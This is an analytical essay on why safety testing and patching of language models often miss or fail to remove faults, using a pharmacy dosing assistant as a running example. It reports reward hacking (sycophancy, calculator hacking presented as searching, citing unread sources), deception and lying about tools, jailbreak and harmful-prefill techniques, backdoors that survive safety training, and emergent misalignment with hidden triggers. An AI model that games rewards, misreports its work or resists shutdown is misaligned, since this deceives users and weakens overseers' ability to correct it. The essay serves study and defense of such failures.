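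Retesting therefore has to do more than show that the original complaint has gone away. Littlewood explains that an ordinary program that fails on one input will in principle always fail on it until someone repairs the fault, so one successful rerun is good evidence of a repair. A single successful rerun is very weak evidence for a language model. If the pharmacy's assistant misreads one in 20 of the questions that leave out pounds, it will pass a single rerun 95% of the time even if the patch did nothing. It would take about 60 correct answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that the patch had reduced the error rate at all, and about 3,000 in a row, on suitably varied questions, to show that the rate was below one in 1,000.

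The pharmacy also has to check that the patch hasn't damaged anything else, which requires fresh questions of every kind that parents ask. Rerunning the old test set helps detect damage to behaviour that used to be sound, but it is a poor way to find other old faults. Bishop and Bloomfield usually left repeated tests out of their count of usage because, if repairs work perfectly, rerunning tests that the program has already passed will reveal no new faults.

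A change in how people use the system can also make old tests less informative. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, gives the example of a small program with two branches. Testers send 99% of inputs down one branch, but real users' inputs split evenly between the two. The upper bound on the failure rate becomes 17 times higher because users rely heavily on code that testers barely tried. Bishop can calculate this by counting how often each piece of code runs. A language model uses largely the same weights for a question about pounds as for one about kilograms, so its developer can't make the same count.

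### Faults without separate lines of code

Bishop and Bloomfield's model suits programs whose faults engineers can locate and repair one at a time. With a language model, the number of faults depends on how someone describes them. The assistant's trouble with pounds could count as one fault, or as thousands, one for each slightly different wording. Engineers can estimate N, the number of faults, from the length of an ordinary program, but there is no obvious way to do this for a neural network, and without N they can't calculate the limit N/(et).

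How to count faults depends on what a repair does. If one round of training corrects the assistant's reading of pounds in every wording, it makes sense to count the problem as one fault. If training corrects only the wordings in its examples, each remaining wording behaves like a separate, very rare fault. Bishop and Bloomfield consider the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, in which no amount of testing and repair changes the failure rate. A model whose patches corrected only the exact prompts that had failed would come close to this case.

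The calculation is too pessimistic if patches generalise well. Suppose that repairing each of the ten common faults in the earlier example also removed 10% of the remaining rare ones. About 350 of the 1,000 rare faults would then be left instead of 990, and testers would never have seen most of the removed faults. Developers can also find more rare faults by searching for them deliberately instead of waiting for them to appear in random tests.

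This account is too optimistic if a patch disrupts behaviour that used to be sound. In ordinary software, changing one function often doesn't affect distant parts of the program. Further training, however, changes weights that the language model also uses for other tasks, so a patch for dosage questions could make the assistant worse at recognising an emergency. A filter or a new instruction leaves the weights unchanged, but it can still block or alter good answers.

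The model of many faults treats a repaired fault as gone, but safety training may only make the failure less likely. Suppose a patch reduces the rate of each of the ten common faults to one in 100,000. The system's failure rate falls from 0.011 to 0.0011, almost the same as after a complete repair. In the next 10,000 tests, the ten old faults would cause only about one failure. Yet all ten would still exist, and someone who knew what used to trigger one could keep trying it until the system failed again.

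## How loopholes pass testing, appear after release and return when blocked

Some of a language model's faults exist because training rewarded the behaviour behind them, whereas Bishop and Bloomfield's model of repair treats faults as accidents. A loophole is behaviour that satisfies the training signal, or the wording of a rule, but defeats its purpose. Training strengthens a loophole because it scores well, and a test that scores answers the same way will count it as a success.

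### Loopholes, random errors and missing abilities

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant knows the right dose but gets a digit wrong in one answer out of 10,000. This is a random error, and a parent who asks again will almost certainly get the right answer. If the assistant never learned to convert stones into kilograms, it lacks an ability, and asking again won't help. With a loophole, the assistant could do what the pharmacy wants, but it has learned to do something else that scores at least as well. More practice would help the assistant convert stones, but fixing a loophole usually requires changing what earns a high score.

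It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was more willing than earlier models to make up an answer in a test that removed the images from questions about images. OpenAI found that part of this apparent decline came from prompts that set strict formats, such as "Only output an integer", which left the model no way to report that it had no image. An invented integer satisfied the wording of the instruction but defeated its purpose. Some of the invented answers may have had other causes.

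### Two policies with the same score

A policy is the way a system chooses its response in each situation it might meet. Training scores a policy on finitely many situations, and policies that behave alike in all of them get the same score, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere. If 20 kinds of situation are missing from training, and the system could handle each in either of two ways, more than a million policies share the top score. What the model has already learned makes training more likely to reach some of these policies than others, and many of the likelier ones are sensible, which is why models often cope well with new situations.

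Suppose the pharmacy wants its assistant to base every dose on the product leaflet. In training, an answer earns one point for the right volume of syrup and one for citing the leaflet. The pharmacy sells only one syrup, which contains 24 mg of paracetamol per millilitre, and the right dose is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. One policy is to read the concentration in the leaflet before answering. Another is to use a memorised concentration and cite the leaflet without opening it.

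| Question | Opens the leaflet | Cites it unopened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg child, old syrup | 6.25 ml, 2 points | 6.25 ml, 2 points |
| 20 kg child, old syrup | 12.5 ml, 2 points | 12.5 ml, 2 points |
| 20 kg child, new syrup (50 mg per ml) | 6 ml, 2 points | 12.5 ml, 1 point |

While the pharmacy sells only the old syrup, the two policies get the same score on every dosage question, whether the testers ask 500 or 5 million. Once the new syrup arrives, the second policy recommends 625 mg for a child who should get 300 mg. If half the parents buy the new syrup, half the answers are overdoses. Rare random errors seldom cause such a jump in the failure rate, but a policy that uses a loophole can fail in every case of a new kind.

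Training may even reward the loophole. If the pharmacy deducts a hundredth of a point for each document the assistant opens, because opening documents takes time, the assistant scores higher on every training question by citing the leaflet without opening it.

Testers could tell the policies apart by putting an altered leaflet in the test, or by checking the log to see whether the assistant opened the leaflet. Either way, someone must first suspect that the assistant might cite a document it hasn't read. A developer who suspected this would probably have scored the training answers differently too. Training and tests therefore tend to miss the same problems, especially when the same people design both.

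Training and safety tests sometimes share the same data. GPT-5.2 scored almost perfectly on two of OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or a tool's output to take control of the model. OpenAI acknowledges that the test cases came from data it had used for training, so the scores don't show how the model would handle a new kind of attack. The model may have learned to ignore planted instructions in general, or only those that resemble the training examples.

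### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, a behavior usually called sycophancy. Sycophancy is a loophole in human approval if sycophantic models work as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes, by exploiting quirks in the people who judge their answers so that the answers look better without being better.

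OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an updated model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised that this behaviour could endanger people's mental health.

OpenAI rates such a model's training answers on several signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used its memory of a user, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The button feedback probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

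OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those of the old one, and these users seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. None of the evaluations used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its statement of how its models should behave explicitly discourages sycophancy.

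The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because its metrics also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up would tend to do well in the test whether its answers had become more helpful or only more agreeable. Similarly, the pharmacy can't tell whether a leaflet was read by counting citations.

OpenAI's expert testers had also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concern was more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and satisfied users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

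The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The problem that the tests had missed therefore appeared within a few days of real use. One reason may be that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier and hadn't made a main focus of its safety work. Agreeing too readily with someone's plan to stop taking medication could do far more harm than agreeing with their choice of font.

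Restoring the old version was a more reliable repair than penalising flattery in the new one because it removed the changes that had caused the problem, but it also removed any improvements those changes had made. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used their feedback. It later added sycophancy to its release tests and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the only evidence was proxy measurements or testers' impressions.

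Better tests for a known problem don't ensure that related problems decline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes new tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the model. But according to measurements by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance in real use about two and a half times as often as GPT-5.2.

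### Calculator hacking

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Its reasoning version introduced a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. A user could easily believe the model had looked something up when it had only done arithmetic.

OpenAI classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking, the standard term for exploiting a loophole in a training reward. Neither its summary nor the paper by Williams and colleagues identifies the reward responsible. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI calls the behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Training probably gave some credit for using the browser, or for appearing to have searched, without checking that the model had found anything. This explanation is an inference, based partly on the name.

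OpenAI wasn't tracking the behaviour when it released GPT-5.1. To measure it, Williams and colleagues had a grading model read all of GPT-5.1's written reasoning as well as its final answer, since the answer alone may look normal. OpenAI notes that tests built around known failures tend to miss new ones, because someone must first know what to measure.

In GPT-5.1, calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour that OpenAI plotted for the series. That would put it above 322 cases per 100,000 replies, the rate at which GPT-5.4 presented invented facts as true. In GPT-5.2, calculator hacking fell to 11 cases per 100,000 replies, a drop by a factor of roughly 30 or more. Williams and colleagues don't describe a fix. OpenAI may have corrected the reward or trained against the behaviour, or an unrelated change in training may have reduced it.

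The behaviour had almost vanished, but it became more common again in GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI already knew about it. The rate rose to 35 per 100,000, more than three times the rate in GPT-5.2 but still far below the rate in GPT-5.1. OpenAI had included the behaviour in its checks before release, and it took the results as a further sign that very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely.

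### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a much less serious habit to its cause. After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed some uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common.

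ChatGPT users could then choose a personality called Nerdy, which was instructed to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Those figures imply about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. It was meant to encourage playfulness in general, but mentioning a goblin was an easy way to earn it.

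The habit also spread to conversations where nobody had chosen the personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as creature words became more common with those instructions during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. Reusing the model's answers as training examples could reinforce the habit. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

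In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 still used these words more than GPT-5.4 had, but OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause, so the increase doesn't show that the repair failed. In the meantime, the company gave Codex, its coding agent, an instruction that discouraged mentions of goblins.

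The case is trivial for safety, but it shows that a reward can affect behavior well beyond the situations in which developers apply it. A test limited to the Nerdy personality would have missed the spread, and the habit grew gradually, without the sharp fall in a test score that often reveals a fault. OpenAI also took several months to trace it, even though mentions of goblins are easy to count. A loophole that changed the quality of medical advice would be much harder to measure.

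### Why a blocked behaviour might return

When developers find a loophole, they can remove the reward behind it or add a penalty for the behaviour. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in an online encyclopedia covering AI alignment, argues that penalties are often unreliable. Suppose a system searches for the highest-scoring option and chooses one its developers dislike, so they add a penalty that covers it. Whatever gave that option its high score probably gives similar options high scores too, so the system will tend to choose the most similar option that the penalty doesn't cover.

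Suppose the pharmacy scores answers by how satisfied parents are. A father asks whether he can give his feverish child another dose after two hours, and the right answer is that doses should be at least four hours apart. The scores below are invented, and each penalty deducts 100 points from one kind of answer.

| Answer to the father | Original score | After one penalty | After two penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
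| An early dose is fine | 95 | −5 | −5 |
| Many parents give one early | 92 | 92 | −8 |
| The dose is 12.5 ml (no mention of timing) | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Wait until four hours have passed | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| No answer | 20 | 20 | 20 |

At first the assistant tells the father that an early dose is fine. When the pharmacy penalises that, the highest-scoring answer left is that many parents give a dose early, which is no safer. After a second penalty, the assistant states the dose but leaves out the timing. After a third, the safe answer scores highest.

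The penalties work once no harmful answer scores above the intended answer's 70 points. If each penalty covers only one kind of answer, the pharmacy needs one for every kind of harmful answer that scores above 70. It could avoid adding these penalties by having pharmacists score the answers, which should put the safe answer first from the start.

The safe answer may not keep the highest score. Suppose the pharmacy later lets the assistant recommend products. It could then offer the father a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol, and he might be pleased enough to give that answer 90 points. No existing penalty covers it. New abilities give the assistant new options, and earlier patches may not apply to them.

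Arbital's example is a powerful AI with the goal of making people happy. Its programmers stop it from giving people heroin, so it gives them cocaine instead. When they prohibit a list of drugs, it starts to research a new one. After several more patches it seems to behave well, until it becomes capable enough to alter people's brains directly.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, the system must be searching for options by a criterion that also favours options similar to the blocked one. Second, there must be too many similar options for developers to list. In tic-tac-toe, developers can check every square, so banning the centre leaves no equivalent move they could have missed. Third, developers must be unable to state exactly what they want. Chess has far too many positions to list, but its rules define a win exactly, so programmers don't have to keep patching the definition.

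A program called Eurisko met these conditions in the early 1980s. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, used it to design fleets for a naval war game. The rules required each fleet to keep some ships back as fuel tenders, and Eurisko suggested using warships as the tenders so that they could change places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to slow this exchange. Lenat reported that the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

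Arbital's *Patch resistance* applies the idea more widely. A problem is patch-resistant if simple repairs tend to make it reappear somewhere else, though it may still be solvable. One of the two main reasons Arbital gives to expect this is that some behaviour helps with almost any goal. For example, a system that can achieve more while it is running has a reason to resist being switched off, and blocking one form of resistance doesn't remove that reason.

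The other is that the developers' aim may be too complicated for a simple rule to capture. If an AI's goal is to make people smile, it might force their mouths into smiles. If the developers change the goal to producing the brain states that normally cause smiles, it might use drugs to produce them. Each new rule fixes one difference between what the developers wrote and what they wanted, but leaves others.

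Arbital compares this with an older difficulty in AI. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless an earthquake may have set it off. Researchers who tried to express such reasoning in formal logic kept having to add special cases. Causal models, which represent what causes what, later handled the whole class of problems compactly. This history supports both sides of the argument, because adding special cases didn't work but finding a better representation did.

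### How well language models fit the argument

In the comments on Arbital's first article, a reader named Paul objects that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise a simple goal and then add penalties for bad solutions. On this view, the argument is a good reason to avoid such designs but weak evidence about the systems people will actually build. The reply is that advanced systems of other designs may still choose the highest-scoring option from a very large set. The disagreement is about whether real systems search this way.

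An ordinary chatbot mostly doesn't. When it answers a question, it draws one word after another from probabilities it has already learned, without comparing every possible answer by score. The search takes place largely in training, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces, and developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In a standard version of this method, the ideal result is to give each answer a probability proportional to

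starting probability × e^(score/β)

A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Suppose that after the first penalty, the pharmacy's assistant tells 98% of fathers to wait and 2% that many parents give a dose early. This bad answer scores 22 points higher. If β is 10, further training raises the share of bad answers from 2% to about 16%. If β is 5, the share rises to about 62%. But if the bad answer started at one in a million, the same training with β at 5 would raise it only to about one in 12,000.

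So a language model may switch to the next-best loophole only sometimes, or never. This depends on how often the model already uses that loophole, how much higher the loophole scores than the intended answer, and how strongly training optimises for the score. Stronger optimisation makes the model more like the maximiser in Arbital's argument.

Agents pursuing a goal can also weigh up options as they work. In one set of experiments, agents had to win games of tic-tac-toe or chess against a computer opponent. An agent could cheat or give up some of its points for a legitimate hint. The most capable models cheated more often as the hint required more points, while less capable ones did not. This is limited evidence from artificial games, but it suggests that greater ability can bring an agent's behaviour closer to the argument's first condition.

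Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested instead that the system learn what its patches are for. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one, then a red one after they forbid blue. Instead of adding a rule for every colour, they could treat the existing rules as examples and have the robot infer that it shouldn't break any vase. Even the first rule requires some generalisation, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light.

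Language models may find the general rule easier to learn than a list of colours, because they have already learned from human writing what a vase is, and probably that owners don't want their belongings broken. Arbital's heroin example seems less convincing for a system that already understands how heroin and cocaine are related.

But patches are also training data, and several rules can fit the same patches. The robot's examples fit "don't break vases", "don't break ornaments" and "don't break anything the owner will notice". A few more examples could rule out one mistaken rule and leave another. According to Arbital, no set of examples written by people is likely to cover everything people care about. Armstrong left open whether a system could learn enough from patches to infer very different restrictions, and whether it might learn to manipulate people instead.

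### What has happened to penalised behaviour

Training against an unwanted behaviour can make it much rarer. OpenAI reported that training two models to reason about a set of rules before acting reduced their covert actions in tests about 30-fold. However, rare serious failures remained, and the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the result.

OpenAI found GPT-5.2 deceptive in 1.6% of cases in real use, significantly less often than GPT-5.1. But failures increased in some areas, including the questions with missing images. In some coding tests where the task didn't match the code supplied, the model tried to write the entire project from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign, because the model made an honest attempt instead of falsely claiming success. If earlier training had discouraged false claims, a milder behaviour might have replaced the blocked one,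 but the results can't establish that.

Williams and colleagues found a similar mixture of improvements and regressions in the next release. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to 18 per 100,000 replies, and false claims to be working in the background fell from 16 to 8, but lying about tools roughly tripled and calculator hacking also increased. The eight tracked kinds of dishonest or evasive behaviour totalled about 954 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 1,131 for GPT-5.4, though a single reply may count under more than one kind.

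The total therefore stayed roughly similar while the mix of behaviours changed considerably. Blocked behaviour could have taken new forms, or each kind could have risen and fallen for its own reasons. An outsider can't tell these explanations apart without knowing which behaviours OpenAI had trained against. Calculator hacking doesn't settle the question, since it returned in its original form.

The goblins are a small example of why the breadth of a patch matters. A filter for only "goblin" and "gremlin" would have left raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in the training data. OpenAI looked for related words and found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter for every animal would have removed good examples too. The raccoons were part of the same habit from the beginning, and there is no sign that the model began mentioning them because anyone had blocked goblins.

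These results support the claim that a patch often leaves related failures behind, but they don't show that released language models regularly replace a penalised behaviour with the most similar unpenalised one. To test that, a developer could train two copies of the same model, penalise a known loophole in only one, and compare how often each showed related behaviour that nobody had penalised.

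## How far safety training reaches beyond the failures it targets

After finding a failure, a developer can change the text given to the model, block some of its inputs or outputs, or change the model itself. These patches differ in how many other failures they are likely to prevent and in how easy that is to predict.

### What each kind of patch changes

An instruction changes the model's input but not its weights. The pharmacy's rule about asking for a missing unit is a sentence the model reads before each question. Which questions the rule affects depends on how the model interprets it, and the old errors return if someone deletes it.

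A filter screens a model's inputs or outputs. The pharmacy could block every reply that recommends more than 500 mg of paracetamol for a child. This would stop a 625 mg overdose even if nobody had foreseen its cause. But it would let through a 400 mg overdose for a baby and block the correct dose for a heavy teenager. The model still makes the same mistakes, but the filter stops some of them from reaching parents.

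Training changes the model's weights, whether the developer supplies sample answers or uses reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scored answers. The pharmacy might write 500 questions that leave out the unit and pair each with a reply that asks for it. Those examples don't specify when else the model should ask. It could learn to ask only when a parent gives a weight, to ask whenever any number lacks a unit, or to ask so often that parents give up. A developer can read an instruction or a filter's code and get some idea of what it covers, but only an experiment can show how far training reaches.

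### How to measure a patch's reach

A patch generalises narrowly if it reduces only the failures in its training examples and close variants of them, and broadly if it also reduces related failures that the examples left out. To tell which has happened, a developer collects several related kinds of failure, trains the model to avoid some of them and tests it on the rest. Comparing the results with those of an unpatched copy shows how much the patch reduced the kinds of failure left out of training.

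A convenient measure is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the patch closes:

(score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If the pharmacy's assistant handles 60% of the held-out questions correctly before the patch and 90% afterwards, the patch has closed three quarters of the gap to 100%. If this fraction is zero, the patch had no effect on those questions, and if it is negative, the patch made the assistant worse at them.

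How well a safety patch does on held-out failures depends on how different they are from the ones it was trained on. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, hold out new scenarios from the same benchmark, a different dataset, or a different format, such as an agent using tools, but they always choose tests that involve the same mechanism as the training. In their view, a model that lies under pressure has a different problem from one that lies because someone told it to, and a fix for one need not help with the other. Good results on such tests are evidence that a patch works in new settings, but not that it corrects failures with other causes.

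### Early evidence of narrow reach

In 2023, safety training often did not cover everything a model could do. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which were among the leading models at the time. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 answered requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. But attacks that changed the form of such requests succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts. These included all 32 prompts adapted from the companies' own adversarial tests, so the attacks brought back failures that developers had already trained against.

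Wei and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training fails on some prompts. First, a model's main training covers far more varied text than its safety training, so the model can follow some unusual requests that its safety training never covered. They call this mismatched generalisation. Second, training also rewards the model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict with safety. More varied examples of refusal should help with the first problem, but the second doesn't come from a lack of examples. They expected that larger models would solve neither problem, and that greater ability might widen the mismatch unless developers extended safety training to match.

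The 96% result shows that a model can improve greatly on direct requests and still have almost no protection against the same requests in another form. It is not an estimate for current systems, because developers have long since replaced these models and the researchers designed their attacks to succeed.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusals depended heavily on their first few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, began its replies to 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version from before safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure fell to 2.1%, so on this test the stock opening alone prevented most of the harmful answers.

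Conversely, when the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chance that a safety-trained model would continue it rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People who write sample refusals don't write ones that start to help and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the point where it would be penalized for a harmful continuation.

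Safety training can affect more than the opening of a reply. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a harmful reply turns into a refusal, and the resulting models often resisted common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses unsafe text well into a reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its average effect was 2.7 times that of a standard method, and the models were also harder to attack with a harmful opening. The refusals of 2024 therefore seem to have been shallow because of the training examples and methods used, which developers can change.

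Also in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted unwanted behaviour in models and found that it could survive safety training. Planted faults may differ from accidental ones, so this result doesn't show how often ordinary safety training leaves faults behind.

### Repairs for ten kinds of failure

The most extensive recent evidence that safety training can have broad effects beyond the failures it targets comes from Chen and colleagues, who had AI agents develop the training methods. Teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to reduce one kind of failure, such as deception, sycophancy, hallucination or compliance with jailbreaks, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on a single chip, get its scores on three to five benchmarks and try again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers hid the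 benchmarks' test questions from the agents and held out a further benchmark without revealing which one it was.

The agents succeeded with all ten kinds of failure. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmarks that guided the work. On the held-out benchmarks, models patched with the leading method outscored the unpatched model in all ten cases. The gains also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. When the researchers tested the patched models with Petri, in which one model invents conversations meant to provoke another into failing, they did better than the unpatched models in almost every comparison.

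The size of the improvement varied widely. Petri's judge gives each conversation a score from 1 to 10 for its worst moment, with 1 the safest. For prompt injection, the average score in three-turn conversations fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way to the best possible score. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, or 28% of the way, although the agents had closed more than 80% of the gap on the deception benchmarks. The deception patch generalised, but much of its benefit did not carry over to conversations invented by another model.

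In a further experiment by Chen and colleagues, the repairs were no longer broad when each team of agents could see its score on only one benchmark. For the team working on prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it could see. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the patch made the model worse on one of them. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark, had similar results. Their typical gains on the chosen benchmark ranged from 24% to 79% of the gap, while the average change on benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero.

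The same sort of agent, training the same model, produced a narrow or a broad patch depending on how varied its tests were. A developer who fixes a failure and then tests only for that failure is in much the same position as the teams with one benchmark. The remedy is to judge each candidate patch on several versions of the problem and hold back another version for a final check.

### What the repairs cost

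The repairs seem to have made the models worse at following instructions. On a standard test of whether replies obey exact requirements, such as a word limit, scores fell after all ten repairs, and by 9.5 to 12 points after five of them. Chen and colleagues checked whether each method damaged a model's abilities and rejected those that failed, but the check could miss losses of up to about 11 to 13 points, and all ten repairs passed. No single drop was statistically clear. If the repairs were harmless and the results independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in 1,000. The results weren't fully independent, since every repair was tested on the same 200 prompts and some started from the same model, but a real loss still seems likely. The repair for reward hacking also lowered the score on a school mathematics test by 10 points.

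A model can also look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues studied this in week-long runs in which agents tried to reduce ten kinds of failure at once in two larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the best version that passed every check closed roughly a fifth of the gap. Another version scored more than twice as well, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 versions they rejected, 69 failed this same check.

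Fixing one kind of failure seldom made another much worse. About a third of the versions of the 32-billion-parameter model improved on all ten kinds. Giving harmful help was the failure that most often got worse, doing so in 135 of 340 versions, though the change was rarely statistically significant. The researchers also rejected versions that showed more signs of evaluation awareness. That check relied on what the model wrote, so a model that recognised a test without mentioning it would have passed.

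A small number of training examples can have a wide effect on a leading model. Claude Sonnet 5 assembled about 2,400 examples for a partly safety-trained early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap on a Petri test of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%, only seven percentage points more. The full training still left 28% of the gap.

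All ten failures were common and easy to measure. The researchers used a benchmark only if the unpatched model scored below 90% on it, and a typical benchmark had about 200 questions. Even a perfect score on 200 questions would leave a 95% upper confidence limit of 1.5% on the failure rate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to work on when a failure is too rare or too new to have a benchmark. They did not test whether the repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which describes the result better.

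### When a narrow lesson spreads

Training can also spread bad behaviour much further than its examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. On subjects unrelated to programming, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

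Researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a good reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misbehaviour then largely disappeared. The code was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the requests implied about the assistant's intentions.

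In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it after training on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The team also found a pattern of internal activity that it associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. Training seems to have brought out a character that the model could already represent. One explanation, from work described in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), is that the training algorithm learns generally bad behavior more easily than bad behavior in only one area.

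The spread is sometimes narrower. Wang and colleagues trained a model that exploited loopholes in real programming tasks, and it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

If different bad behaviours share a cause, correcting one might also correct the others. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 good examples was enough to eliminate the misbehaviour of a model trained on insecure code, as measured by their 44-question test. Good examples worked even when they were unrelated to safety. This suggests that a developer could remove a very broad fault quickly.

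### What the standard test missed

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at this kind of repair in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They asked the repaired copies eight general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They tested each question both alone and with an instruction to write the answer inside a piece of Python code, which made the prompt look more like the insecure code used in the first round of fine-tuning.

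When given the question alone, the repaired copies gave almost no misaligned answers. Adding the Python instruction raised the rate tenfold, to 0.41%. GPT-4o without the bad training gave no misaligned answers. The repair had greatly reduced the fault but not eliminated it, although a standard test made the repair look complete.

This result rests on a small number of failures. Three trained copies each answered eight questions 100 times, giving 2,400 answers in total, so the 0.41% rate represents about ten failures, compared with about one without the Python instruction. Ten failures in 2,400 answers are consistent with a true rate between about 0.2% and 0.8%, and the failures were concentrated in two of the eight questions. But the researchers found the same pattern when they used a different set of good examples, and when they tested another company's model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

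Much more misalignment stayed hidden when good and bad examples were mixed in a single round of training, as might happen if some bad data slipped into a company's training set. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time to plain questions and 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. None of the model's replies were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

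A third repair, called inoculation prompting, adds an instruction that excuses the bad behaviour to the training that causes it, so that the model is less likely to learn the behaviour as its default. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on training data that makes GPT-4.1 claim to be Hitler when a question uses a certain format. Without the repair, the model did so in 31% of replies to such questions. With it, seven of ten copies did so at most 1% of the time, but nearly all replies named Hitler when the prompt included the instruction from training. Some instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the behaviour back.

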